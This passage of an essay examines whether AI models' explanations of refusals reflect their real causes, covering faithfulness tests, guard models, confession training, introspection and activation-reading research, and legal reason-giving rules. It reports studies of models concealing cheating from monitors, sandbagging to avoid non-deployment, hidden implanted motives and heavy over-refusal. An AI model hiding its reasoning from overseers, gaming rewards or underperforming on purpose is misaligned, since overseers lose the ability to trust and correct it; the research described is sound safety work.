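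A small programming error would have made the evidence look stronger. The program that read the models' answers sometimes recorded a rejected option as the model's choice. This happened in 17.1% of the answers Rastogi could check. In one answer, the model named its chosen film and then ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, but the program recorded *The Hole in the Wall*. With this error left in, six of the twelve comparisons would have been significant instead of four. Tests of refusals can go wrong in a similar way. A program that searches for "I can't" may count a reduced answer as a refusal or miss a refusal that is worded unusually.

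### Editing the label or the rule

To test the "cyber" label, the provider changes the copy that the gate reads and runs the same request again. If the gate still blocks the request, that is evidence against the recorded reason. When Somov and colleagues ran this kind of test on checklists that models had written themselves, the decisions often stayed the same after the edit.

A provider can also edit the rule. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a small guard model that reviews an AI agent's actions under written policies. Operators can change these policies without retraining the model. The researchers edited rules on topics such as data storage and security authorisation, and tested 30 actions whose correct verdict changed with the rule and 30 whose verdict should have stayed the same.

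The guard has two outputs, which can disagree. The first is a verdict of compliant or in violation, and it was right before and after the edit for 21 of the 30 affected actions and all 30 controls. The second classifies the action as safe or unsafe, and it was right for all 30 affected actions. Without the controls, it would have seemed to follow the rule perfectly. But it wrongly labelled six controls unsafe, although they kept data for only 14 days, well within the limit. When the researchers cut that limit from 90 to 30 days, the first output was still "compliant" for all six actions that now broke the rule.

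A log from this system might show the new 30-day limit as the active constraint even though the limit had not affected the verdict. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model, warns that adding a policy to the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model's judgment will follow it. To test the reason recorded for refusing the scan, the provider could exempt office networks from the rule against high-risk security work. If the system still refused the administrator and cited the rule, the recorded reason would have failed the test. The provider would also need to check that the system still refused requests to scan other people's networks, since a guard that had become more permissive about everything would also allow the administrator's scan.

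In Jev-Guard, the guard's diagnosis of an action can't cause a block. A separate permission check decides whether the action runs, and it reads neither the diagnosis nor the detailed policy behind it. Hu and colleagues designed it this way because an investigator may have good reason to save a phishing email that the guard correctly labels harmful. A log could still show "unsafe" beside "blocked" for many actions, much like the labels that a separate program adds after a refusal. Editing the diagnosis would show that it played no part, because the decision would stay the same.

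### Inserting an influence

Researchers can also introduce an influence themselves and check whether the model's explanation mentions it, as in the experiments with hints and with passages inserted into a chain of thought.

In the scan case, the influence might be a web page containing attack code that the administrator's program fetched just before the request. Suppose the model writes the script when the page is absent and refuses when it is present. If the model gave the range of addresses as its reason for refusing, that self-report fails the test, because the range was the same in both versions. The label "cyber" passes, largely because it is vague enough to fit both the web page and the request.

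*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that the test works only when a hint changes the model's answer, which happens less and less with capable models. Otherwise, the explanation has no influence to report. The paper quotes Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning. Hints still changed more than 10,000 answers in Young's test of open-weight models, including some from early 2026. But because the test gets less sensitive as models improve, it is poorly suited to a company that wants to compare each new model with the last.

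### Predicting other decisions

If a stated reason is true, it should help someone predict how the system will respond to other requests. A model that refuses scans because the user hasn't shown permission should answer similar requests that show permission and refuse those that don't. The administrator could write 20 such requests, give a colleague the model's explanation and ask which ones the model will refuse. If the colleague predicts no better than someone who saw only the refusal, the explanation has added nothing useful.

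*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared how four models described their policies for 45 categories of harm with how they responded to test prompts in new conversations. The average agreement per category was 0.80 for OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.25 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Most failures involved a rule stated without exceptions. DeepSeek, for example, said that it always refused requests for religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. It broke this rule on all ten test items. The questionnaire may have encouraged overstated rules, because it presented religious proselytising as a matter of safety policy and required precise criteria.

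The high score for o4-mini is less impressive than it looks, because a model could score well by refusing a lot, and o4-mini refused far more than the others. Under every kind of rule in the study, the model was expected to refuse the plainly harmful prompts, and all the recorded violations came from those prompts. Some of o4-mini's refusals were blocks by Microsoft's content filter, which Mittal counted as refusals by the model. For 13 of the 45 categories, o4-mini gave no usable rule, sometimes because it refused to describe its policy.

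*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much an explanation adds to what an observer could already predict. A model receives a case, such as a description of a patient, and gives an answer and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer and predicts what the first model will say about a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. It makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

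gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Explanations raised the five predictors' average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for predicting diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas. Refusals are probably more like the moral dilemmas, so explanations may help the administrator less than the overall averages suggest.

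The type of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about a passage, and a judge model predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised the judge's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, while reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24 points.

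That difference doesn't show that the earlier reasoning was more faithful. Hong and Roth found that one model's reasoning also helped predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2. Much of its value must therefore have come from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer questions about it.

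### How much credit does a good prediction earn?

Wang argued in May 2026 that language models should not yet be credited with explaining people's decisions. Wang distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it, and thinks researchers often treat evidence for the first two as evidence for the third. To credit a model with an explanation, Wang says, researchers should specify what the explanation is supposed to be right about, show that a weaker system couldn't have produced the same result, use a test suited to the claim, and limit their conclusion to the cases they tested. The same standards can apply when models explain their own decisions.

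*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports a test close to the comparison with a weaker system that Wang asks for. The researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The second model had the case and the answer but no access to how the first model reached it.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from an outsider's explanation |
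|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, the models' own explanations improved predictions more than outsiders' explanations did, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But the outsiders' explanations produced about 90% of the same improvement, so most of the predictive value could have come from any competent explainer who knew only the answer.

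The outsider gave the same answer to the same case, perhaps for the same reason, in which case its explanation may be true of both models. It therefore doesn't follow that 90% of each explanation is rationalisation. The favourable result is compatible with Wang's standard, but it supports only the claim that self-explanations are informative on average about how models classify cases like these.

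Wang's demand to specify the target also applies to the decision record. "The gate blocked this request because its label was cyber" is a claim about software, and a tester can settle it by editing the label. Confirming it doesn't support the further claim that the classifier chose that label because the request covered a range of addresses. That claim is about a trained model, and the tester has to check it by changing the request.

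### Edits with side effects

All these tests assume that the tester can change one thing at a time, which is hard in text. If the administrator replaces the range of addresses with a single machine, the request also becomes shorter and less powerful, and is arguably no longer a network scan. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest that future work could change several concepts together.

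An edit can even have the opposite of its intended effect. A long statement about permission might contain phrases such as "authorised penetration test", which are common in requests about hacking. When researchers reassured GPT-6 Astra about the licensed driver and the safety precautions, its refusals to drive the car began sooner. If the model refuses the scan more often after the administrator adds evidence of permission, permission may still affect its decision, but less than the alarming words in the evidence do. The administrator could check this by stating the permission in several ways, including some without security jargon.

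Changes that shouldn't matter can also affect the decision. When Hu and colleagues reversed the order of the categories offered to Jev-Guard without changing their meaning, it chose the right category for 18 of 24 actions instead of 23. A tester who edited a category and reordered the list at the same time might blame the edit for errors caused by the new order.

### When one of several causes would have been enough

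Suppose the provider vets the administrator and the scan request is still refused. The rule against unvetted users may still have caused the original refusal. The gate may have blocked the first request under that rule, and the model may now be refusing the new one because it lacks evidence of permission. Adding that evidence without the vetting would not have helped, because the gate would still have blocked the request. Changing one thing at a time would therefore make both causes look irrelevant.

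Under written rules, a relevant condition can often change without changing the decision. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), researchers edited the evidence in cases where fixed rules determine the decision, including questions about contracts. Of 978 edits in the test set, 495 left the relevant condition as it was, 256 changed the condition but not the decision, and 227 changed both. The decision therefore stayed the same in more than half of the edits that changed the condition. The researchers constructed these cases, so the share in ordinary use could be quite different.

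Rastogi's results may partly reflect the same problem. When the question was about the order of dates and the inserted fact was a date, the models switched to the repaired candidate only about one time in ten. The stated reasons in the other cases may have been real, because a candidate can lack several things and a model that named only one of them may still reject it for the others.

The remedy is to change the suspected causes together, then restore them one at a time. If the administrator gets the script only with both the vetting and the evidence of permission, then lacking either one was enough to block it. The provider still has to look up which component stopped the original request, because if it was the gate, the missing evidence of permission does not explain that refusal.

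### From an average to a single refusal

Most of these results are averages, but the administrator wants to know about one refusal. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a positive average gain for every model, but its method can identify the explanations that misled all five predictors only once the model's other answers are known. The paper warns that its measure may not be enough for safety-critical uses that need worst-case guarantees.

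Testing the particular request many times gives better evidence, but the result can still be inconclusive. GPT-4o's faithfulness score on the bake sale question was −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. The interval was this wide even though the test used 50 answers to each version of the question and a statistical model that also drew on the other questions.

Repeated runs also test the current version of the system. Since the refusal, the provider may have retrained the classifier, moved the threshold or replaced the model, and the original answer may have depended on a random draw that nobody stored. An auditor can rerun a logged decision made by written rules, but rerunning a refusal by a classifier or a model would require the provider to save everything the system read, including fetched web pages, and to keep the old versions available to run.

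## Can models be trained to report their reasons truthfully?

A tester may need dozens of runs of several versions of a request to check one sentence of explanation. This would take much less work if the model gave the true reason in the first place. Companies can train models to explain themselves just as they train them to answer, but it is hard to decide which explanations to reward because nobody knows the true reason for most decisions. A trainer who scores explanations may only be scoring how good they look.

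### How training can teach concealment

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues warned that training against a model's visible reasoning could lead it to obscure that reasoning. For example, if a model loses reward whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by using it without saying so. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites Baker and colleagues' work when it says that many people consider it unsafe to train frontier models directly on their chains of thought.

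*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) analyses this problem for a coding agent that earns a reward when its code passes a set of tests. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and code, and cancels the reward if it detects cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating, and that passing the tests is worth one point. Open cheating then earns 0.1 points on average and concealed cheating earns 0.9, so training favours concealment. If the agent switched entirely from open to concealed cheating, the monitor would flag 10% of episodes instead of 90%, even though the agent was cheating just as much.

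The paper also considers paying the agent for honestly reporting that it can't solve a task. Whether this helps depends on how large the payment is, what share of reports the developer checks, and sometimes when the payment starts relative to the penalty.

Explanations of refusals face the same pressure if companies train models on human ratings, because raters will probably prefer "you haven't shown that you have permission" to "your request contained the word scan", regardless of which is true.

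### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove the incentive to hide misbehaviour. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual reward system scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a report on that answer, called a confession.
3. The model lists every explicit or implicit instruction and constraint that the answer should have met, says whether it met each one, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
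4. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. This addresses the worry about concealment, because nothing in the report can lower the reward for the answer. But it works only while the developer keeps the two rewards separate. If the developer started using confessions to decide which answers to penalise, the incentive to hide cheating would return.

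In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, apparently to persuade the grader that it had counted. The first sentence had 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all answers, including those that followed instructions. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have left about 22% of its misbehaviour unconfessed. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confess to confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't detected.

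The scoring model lacks ground truth on whether the answer complied, so it could in principle accept a dishonest confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually earn a higher reward anyway. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating is the better strategy for the answer. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but a model that cheated can point to the exact line where it did so, and the judge will probably accept that admission more than half the time.

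OpenAI tested this argument by having a judge that was bad at counting words score both outputs. The model learned to give answers that fooled the judge, but its confessions became more accurate during training and eventually reported nearly every failure.

Word counts are a favourable case, though, because the judge can check an admission by counting the words in one sentence. If a model confesses that it refused a request because of the word "scan", the judge has nothing comparable to check, and a false but respectable reason may be just as easy to write as the true one.

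### Do confessions report causes?

Confessions mostly report whether the model followed its instructions. OpenAI itself distinguishes them from a chain of thought, which it says can show how the model reached its answer.

One test shows the difference between reporting an action and reporting the motive for it. The test gives the model a reason to do badly on purpose by stating that the company won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. Results on this test appeared to get worse after confession training, but when Barak and colleagues read the confessions, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. In these, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the threshold.

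They also gave confessions to a monitor that had to detect whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues weren't surprised, because they had designed confessions to report wrongdoing and using a hint isn't necessarily wrong. They also point out that a model might honestly answer every question in the report and still omit something nobody thought to ask about.

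If the model had quietly supplied a script for only one machine, a confession would expose the change to the administrator by listing the request for a whole range of addresses and showing that the script didn't meet it. A confession would be much less useful after an open refusal. It might list a rule against helping intruders without indicating whether that rule produced the refusal.

Readiness to confess isn't a reliable sign of honesty either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models about bad habits that researchers had trained into other models. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four habits it had never been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

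The same weights produce the answer and the confession, so training one could change the other even when the rewards are separate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers, so training it can't affect the answers.

### Teaching a model its own preferences

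To reward true reasons, a trainer needs decisions whose causes are already known. Plunkett and colleagues created such decisions by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini new preferences.

They invented 100 shoppers, each making one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between two condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor space and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The shopper chose the option with the higher total,

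score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

where each a is the normalised value of an attribute and each w is its weight. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models trained on 50 choices by each shopper but never saw the weights.

The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights that the models had actually learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute when choosing for Macbeth. The model couldn't look back at its choices, and common sense was little help in guessing the weights because they were random.

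They then trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested whether this training improved reports about 100 new shoppers for whom the models had no implanted preferences. The table gives the correlation between reported and actual weights.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the implanted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
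| Implanted weights, before report training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implanted weights, after report training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's existing weights, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's existing weights, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The second row is the most surprising because nobody had yet taught the models to describe their preferences. The low scores in the first row show that they weren't just guessing what a typical buyer wants. After training, the correlations were close to the highest researchers have found for people, about 0.80.

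The last two rows matter most in practice, since a company wants to know about preferences it didn't implant. They are also harder to interpret. A model may choose a large condo because people generally like space, and report that space matters for the same reason, without using any information about how it made the choice.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models observed their own decision-making. The same training may have separately taught the models to choose like Macbeth and to describe Macbeth's tastes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, similarly note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. Stored knowledge could help a model say how much evidence of permission usually matters to it, but would be less help in explaining a single refusal with an unusual cause, such as attack code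 on a web page.

### Training a model to predict the effect of a hint

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* gets its known answers from experiments on the model. In one task, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a randomly chosen hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded whether the hint changed its answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict this.

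In a second task, the explainer had to predict the result of activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input. For example, the researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of", inserted activations from "Rome is the capital of" and checked whether the output changed from France to Italy.

| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Effect of a hint: exactly right | Effect of patching: exactly right |
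|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

These questions are close to what the administrator wants to know about the refusal. The untrained model predicted that the hint would make a difference only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it made a difference in about half of them. Training corrected most of this underestimate.

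The trained Llama model also did fairly well, so a different model can learn much of the skill. Qwen's additional advantage seems to come from its similarity to the model it is explaining. A third task was to describe what activates a given pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. A trained copy of that model scored 49.7 out of 100 on new activations, while a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters scored no more than 33.8.

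The researchers left the original model unchanged and trained a copy to explain it, so strictly speaking, none of these models explains itself. A company using this method would have one model that refuses and another that explains the refusal. The researchers also trained a separate explainer for each kind of question. The explainers worked on new examples of their own task, but this doesn't show that a model trained on hints could explain a refusal. The paper says that people should check such explanations against more rigorous experiments when the stakes are high.

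### Reports of habits the model tries to hide

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) aimed for much wider generalisation. They trained hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with its own implanted behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or introducing mistakes only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of these versions, made that version describe its implanted behaviour.

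Researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden bad habits and were trained not to admit them. An AI investigator identified the habit 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool. The adapter had not been trained on any of these models.

The adapter was less successful at finding reasons. One test model had learned to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, which produced 52 odd behaviours with a common purpose. The model described 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but its descriptions never mentioned that the purpose was to get a high score.

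The adapter also raised false alarms. On two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0% of responses mentioned some behaviour of this kind, but so did 15.8% of responses from comparable models that didn't underperform.

Other work gives more reason to think models can be trained to report their motives truthfully. *Split Personality Training* describes an earlier method that taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives, though researchers had planted the objectives for the experiments.

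### Did the model mean to say "bread"?

A model could report its reasons more reliably if it could consult some trace of what it was about to do. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for such a trace by inserting words that Claude had not generated into its responses.

Developers can prefill a Claude model's reply, which means writing part of it themselves. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind and prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

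The model could have detected this in two ways. It might have reread the sentence and inferred that "bread" was an unlikely answer, or it might have used what it had computed before the reply, which included a prediction of its own next word.

To separate these, Lindsey reran the conversation but added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. The visible text was identical, but the model now disowned the word less often and sometimes claimed it as intentional.

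He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he added the vector for a different word to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect, and it didn't reduce the denials. Adding the "bread" vector later, during the question about whether the word was an accident, didn't reduce them either, so the matching concept had to be present before the reply.

This is good evidence that the model's answer depended partly on an earlier internal state, though calling that state an intention may overstate what it is. The added vector could also have changed how the model understood the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural response to it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

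When the model accepted the planted word, it also invented a reason for having thought of it. In one conversation it confidently gave a plausible reason. In another, the reason was so strange that the model retracted it. The model had some access to whether it had been about to say "bread", but no access to the real reason, which was that a researcher had planted the idea.

People in the choice blindness experiments usually missed the swapped photograph, but Claude usually noticed the swapped word unless Lindsey also altered the trace. Researchers could test refusals in a similar way by prefilling a refusal of the network scan, asking the model whether it meant to refuse, and checking whether adding a refusal vector beforehand changes its answer.

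### How reliable is this access?

This ability was unreliable even in the best-performing models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In a related test, Lindsey told the model that he might plant a concept in its activations and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning planted concepts, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed one.

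Researchers have since reproduced the basic effect in open-weight models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model. Both often detected that something had been planted, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials, but they frequently named the wrong concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that models still detected planted concepts after several changes to the prompt, including a penalty for naming any concept, so a tendency to talk about the concept doesn't explain their claims to notice something.

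Singh and colleagues doubt that these models observe their own states. In the original test, a planted concept and an unusual state always occurred together, so detecting either one was enough to answer correctly. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported that these concepts had been planted too, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models may therefore detect something unusual without identifying its source.

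This criticism applies less to the "bread" experiment, where the planted concept had to match the word. But it is a serious problem for anyone hoping that a model can identify what caused a refusal. A model that can tell only that its state is unusual cannot tell whether the cause was a harmful request, a suspicious web page or a steering vector.

### Reading explanations from activations

Researchers can also train another model to translate a model's activations into English, rather than rely on the model's own account. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activations, using about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a review was positive. They then tested these oracles on models that had learned to give clues to a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with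 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

Nobody has a list of correct answers for what a model was thinking when it refused a scan. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, therefore replaced the known answers with a round trip. One copy of a model, V, turns an activation h into a written explanation. Another copy, R, has to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the error

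‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so explanations earn a reward for containing enough information to recover the activation. People's opinions of them play no part, which removes the pressure to give respectable reasons.

The method helped explain a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on that figure. A separate technique for tracing influences inside the model supported this account. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

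The researchers also tested an explanation by editing it. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of the model's activations, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect. This is evidence that the explanation captured something that influenced the decision.

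Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an audit of a model with a hidden motive. Investigators who had these explanations found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, while those without them found it less than 3% of the time. In the comparison Anthropic emphasises, neither group had the data used to implant the motive, though some investigators in the second group had other tools for examining the model's internals.

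The explanations also contain invented details, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and that claims recurring over several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text the model had read, but they had no such check for claims about its reasoning.

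Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reward itself is the problem. A sentence can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, if V always wrote "white jacket" for a certain pattern, R could learn to turn those words back into the pattern, and both would score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into French, which hardly affected the reconstruction. This test doesn't answer the objection, because a wrong description keeps its meaning when paraphrased or translated, so R could still use it to reconstruct the activation.

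Two methods from September 2026 are meant to reduce such errors. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) train the explanation to identify the range of activations that would fit it, rather than a single one. This slowed the growth of invented claims during training in three families of models. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the text behind an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about it, so a person can inspect the reconstructed text. Their method recovered the gist of a text better than the strongest alternative by up to 17.1 percentage points. Both methods make explanations more accurate about what a model has read, which is easier to verify than why it acted.

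In the administrator's case, the provider could read the activations at the end of the request, see whether the explanations repeatedly mentioned intrusion or missing permission, and then edit that theme to check whether the model still refused. Anthropic warns that the method generates hundreds of tokens per activation. A provider might therefore use it on a disputed refusal, but running it on every token of every conversation would hardly be practical.

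## What reasons must the affected person be given?

A provider that has traced a disputed refusal to its cause still has to decide what to tell the administrator. Suppose the gate blocked the scan because the administrator's program had just fetched a web page containing attack code. The provider could report this, or it could reply only that it doesn't provide high-risk security work to unvetted users and that a script covering a range of addresses counts as high-risk. The second reply would be true and would justify the refusal, but it would leave out what made the system refuse.

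### Is a good justification enough?

One argument for accepting the justification is that the administrator can check it. The rule is public and the request is in the chat history, so anyone can compare the two. The cause is much harder for an outsider to check.

A justification also commits the company to applying it consistently. If the rule about unvetted users is a good reason here, the company should refuse other unvetted users who ask for the same script, and it should drop the objection once it has vetted the administrator. The philosopher Robert Brandom argues that giving a reason consists of taking on commitments like these. In his account, other people keep track of what follows from the reason, and the speaker has to defend or withdraw it when it conflicts with something else they have said. Reporting a cause, such as a classifier score of 0.83, doesn't commit the company to treating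 the next request in any particular way.

A chatbot's justification may not commit anyone to anything, though. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied Brandom's standard to Claude Sonnet in November 2025. He asked it whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and Claude opposed a ban, partly because such companions can provide "genuine comfort". Muhammad then told it to assume that long-term studies had found worse mental health among users. Claude agreed that this would be a reason to reconsider and might make a ban easier to defend, but it never withdrew the claim about comfort. This was a single conversation, and plenty of people would have done no better. Muhammad still seems right to conclude that institutions should be cautious about treating such explanations as a form of accountability.

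Someone has to take responsibility for the justification, and courts can sometimes force a company to do so. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected what it understood to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

One argument for giving the actual reason is that the administrator will act on the reason they are given. After reading the company's reply, they would sensibly apply for vetting. Once they had it, their program might fetch the same web page and the gate might block the scan again. If the company had told them about the page, they could have removed it and had the script the same day.

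Giving the actual reason can also expose bias. Suppose the gate flags scan requests more often when the user writes in clumsy English. Every refused user gets the same correct reply about unvetted users. Nobody could find the bias by comparing the replies with the rule, because the rule covers all these requests and the bias lies in which ones the gate stops. Broad rules make this easier to hide. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »*, relays journalist Arthur Holland Michel's warning that as AI gets better at refusing harmful requests, it will also get better at stifling ideas that threaten only the people who write the rules. A company that used refusals this way could easily cite a broad rule to justify them.

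Much of the disagreement depends on how much discretion the rule leaves. If someone asks for working ransomware, the policy requires a refusal whatever the classifier reacted to, so the user loses little by not knowing the cause. But if a rule permits a refusal without requiring one, a justification shows only that the company was entitled to refuse, not why it chose to refuse this person. American courts made a similar distinction more than 80 years ago.

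### Reasons that American agencies gave at the time

In *SEC v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during its reorganisation, and the SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company. The SEC found no fraud but relied on earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court concluded that those decisions didn't forbid the purchases. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order on the basis of the agency's experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to uphold the order on that ground because the SEC had not relied on that experience when it made the order.

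The Court acknowledged that it treats lower courts differently. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong reason, an appeal court can uphold the result, since it can work out the law for itself. But Congress had given the policy judgement about reorganisations to the SEC. A court that supplied a better reason would be making that judgement in the agency's place.

The managers' victory didn't last. The SEC issued the same order again, this time citing its experience, and in 1947 the Court upheld it.

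*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) applied the rule to a much larger decision. In 2017, the department ended DACA, a programme that protected about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children without legal status. Its acting head's main reason was that the programme was illegal. The following year, a new head left that decision in place but added policy reasons for it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that she could either explain the original reason more fully or make a new decision with new reasons. Since she had chosen to defend the old decision, the Court disregarded the added reasons and ruled against the department, by five votes to four. Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule should exclude only reasons that lawyers invent in court, not reasons that an agency's own head adds later.

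This rule requires an agency to give its reason in time, but the stated reason may not be the real one. Judges ordinarily avoid investigating what officials were thinking. They made an exception in 2019, after the Secretary of Commerce decided to add a citizenship question to the census. He said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights, but the record showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court accepted that he had the power to ask about citizenship, but rejected the decision because strong evidence suggested that his stated reason was contrived.

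Neither rule binds a private company, but both could matter if a federal agency used a language model to reject an application. The agency could not easily defend the rejection with an explanation it asked the model to write after being sued. But it could make the decision again and give a better reason, as the SEC did.

### What American lenders must disclose

US credit law comes much closer to requiring the actual reason. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain refusals, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that the reasons must be specific and accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

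The official commentary on Regulation B gives the example of a scoring system that counts the age of an applicant's car. If the car's age was a main reason for refusing a loan, the lender has to disclose it, even though the applicant may not see what it has to do with repayment. The lender can't substitute a more respectable reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why the car's age counted against the applicant.

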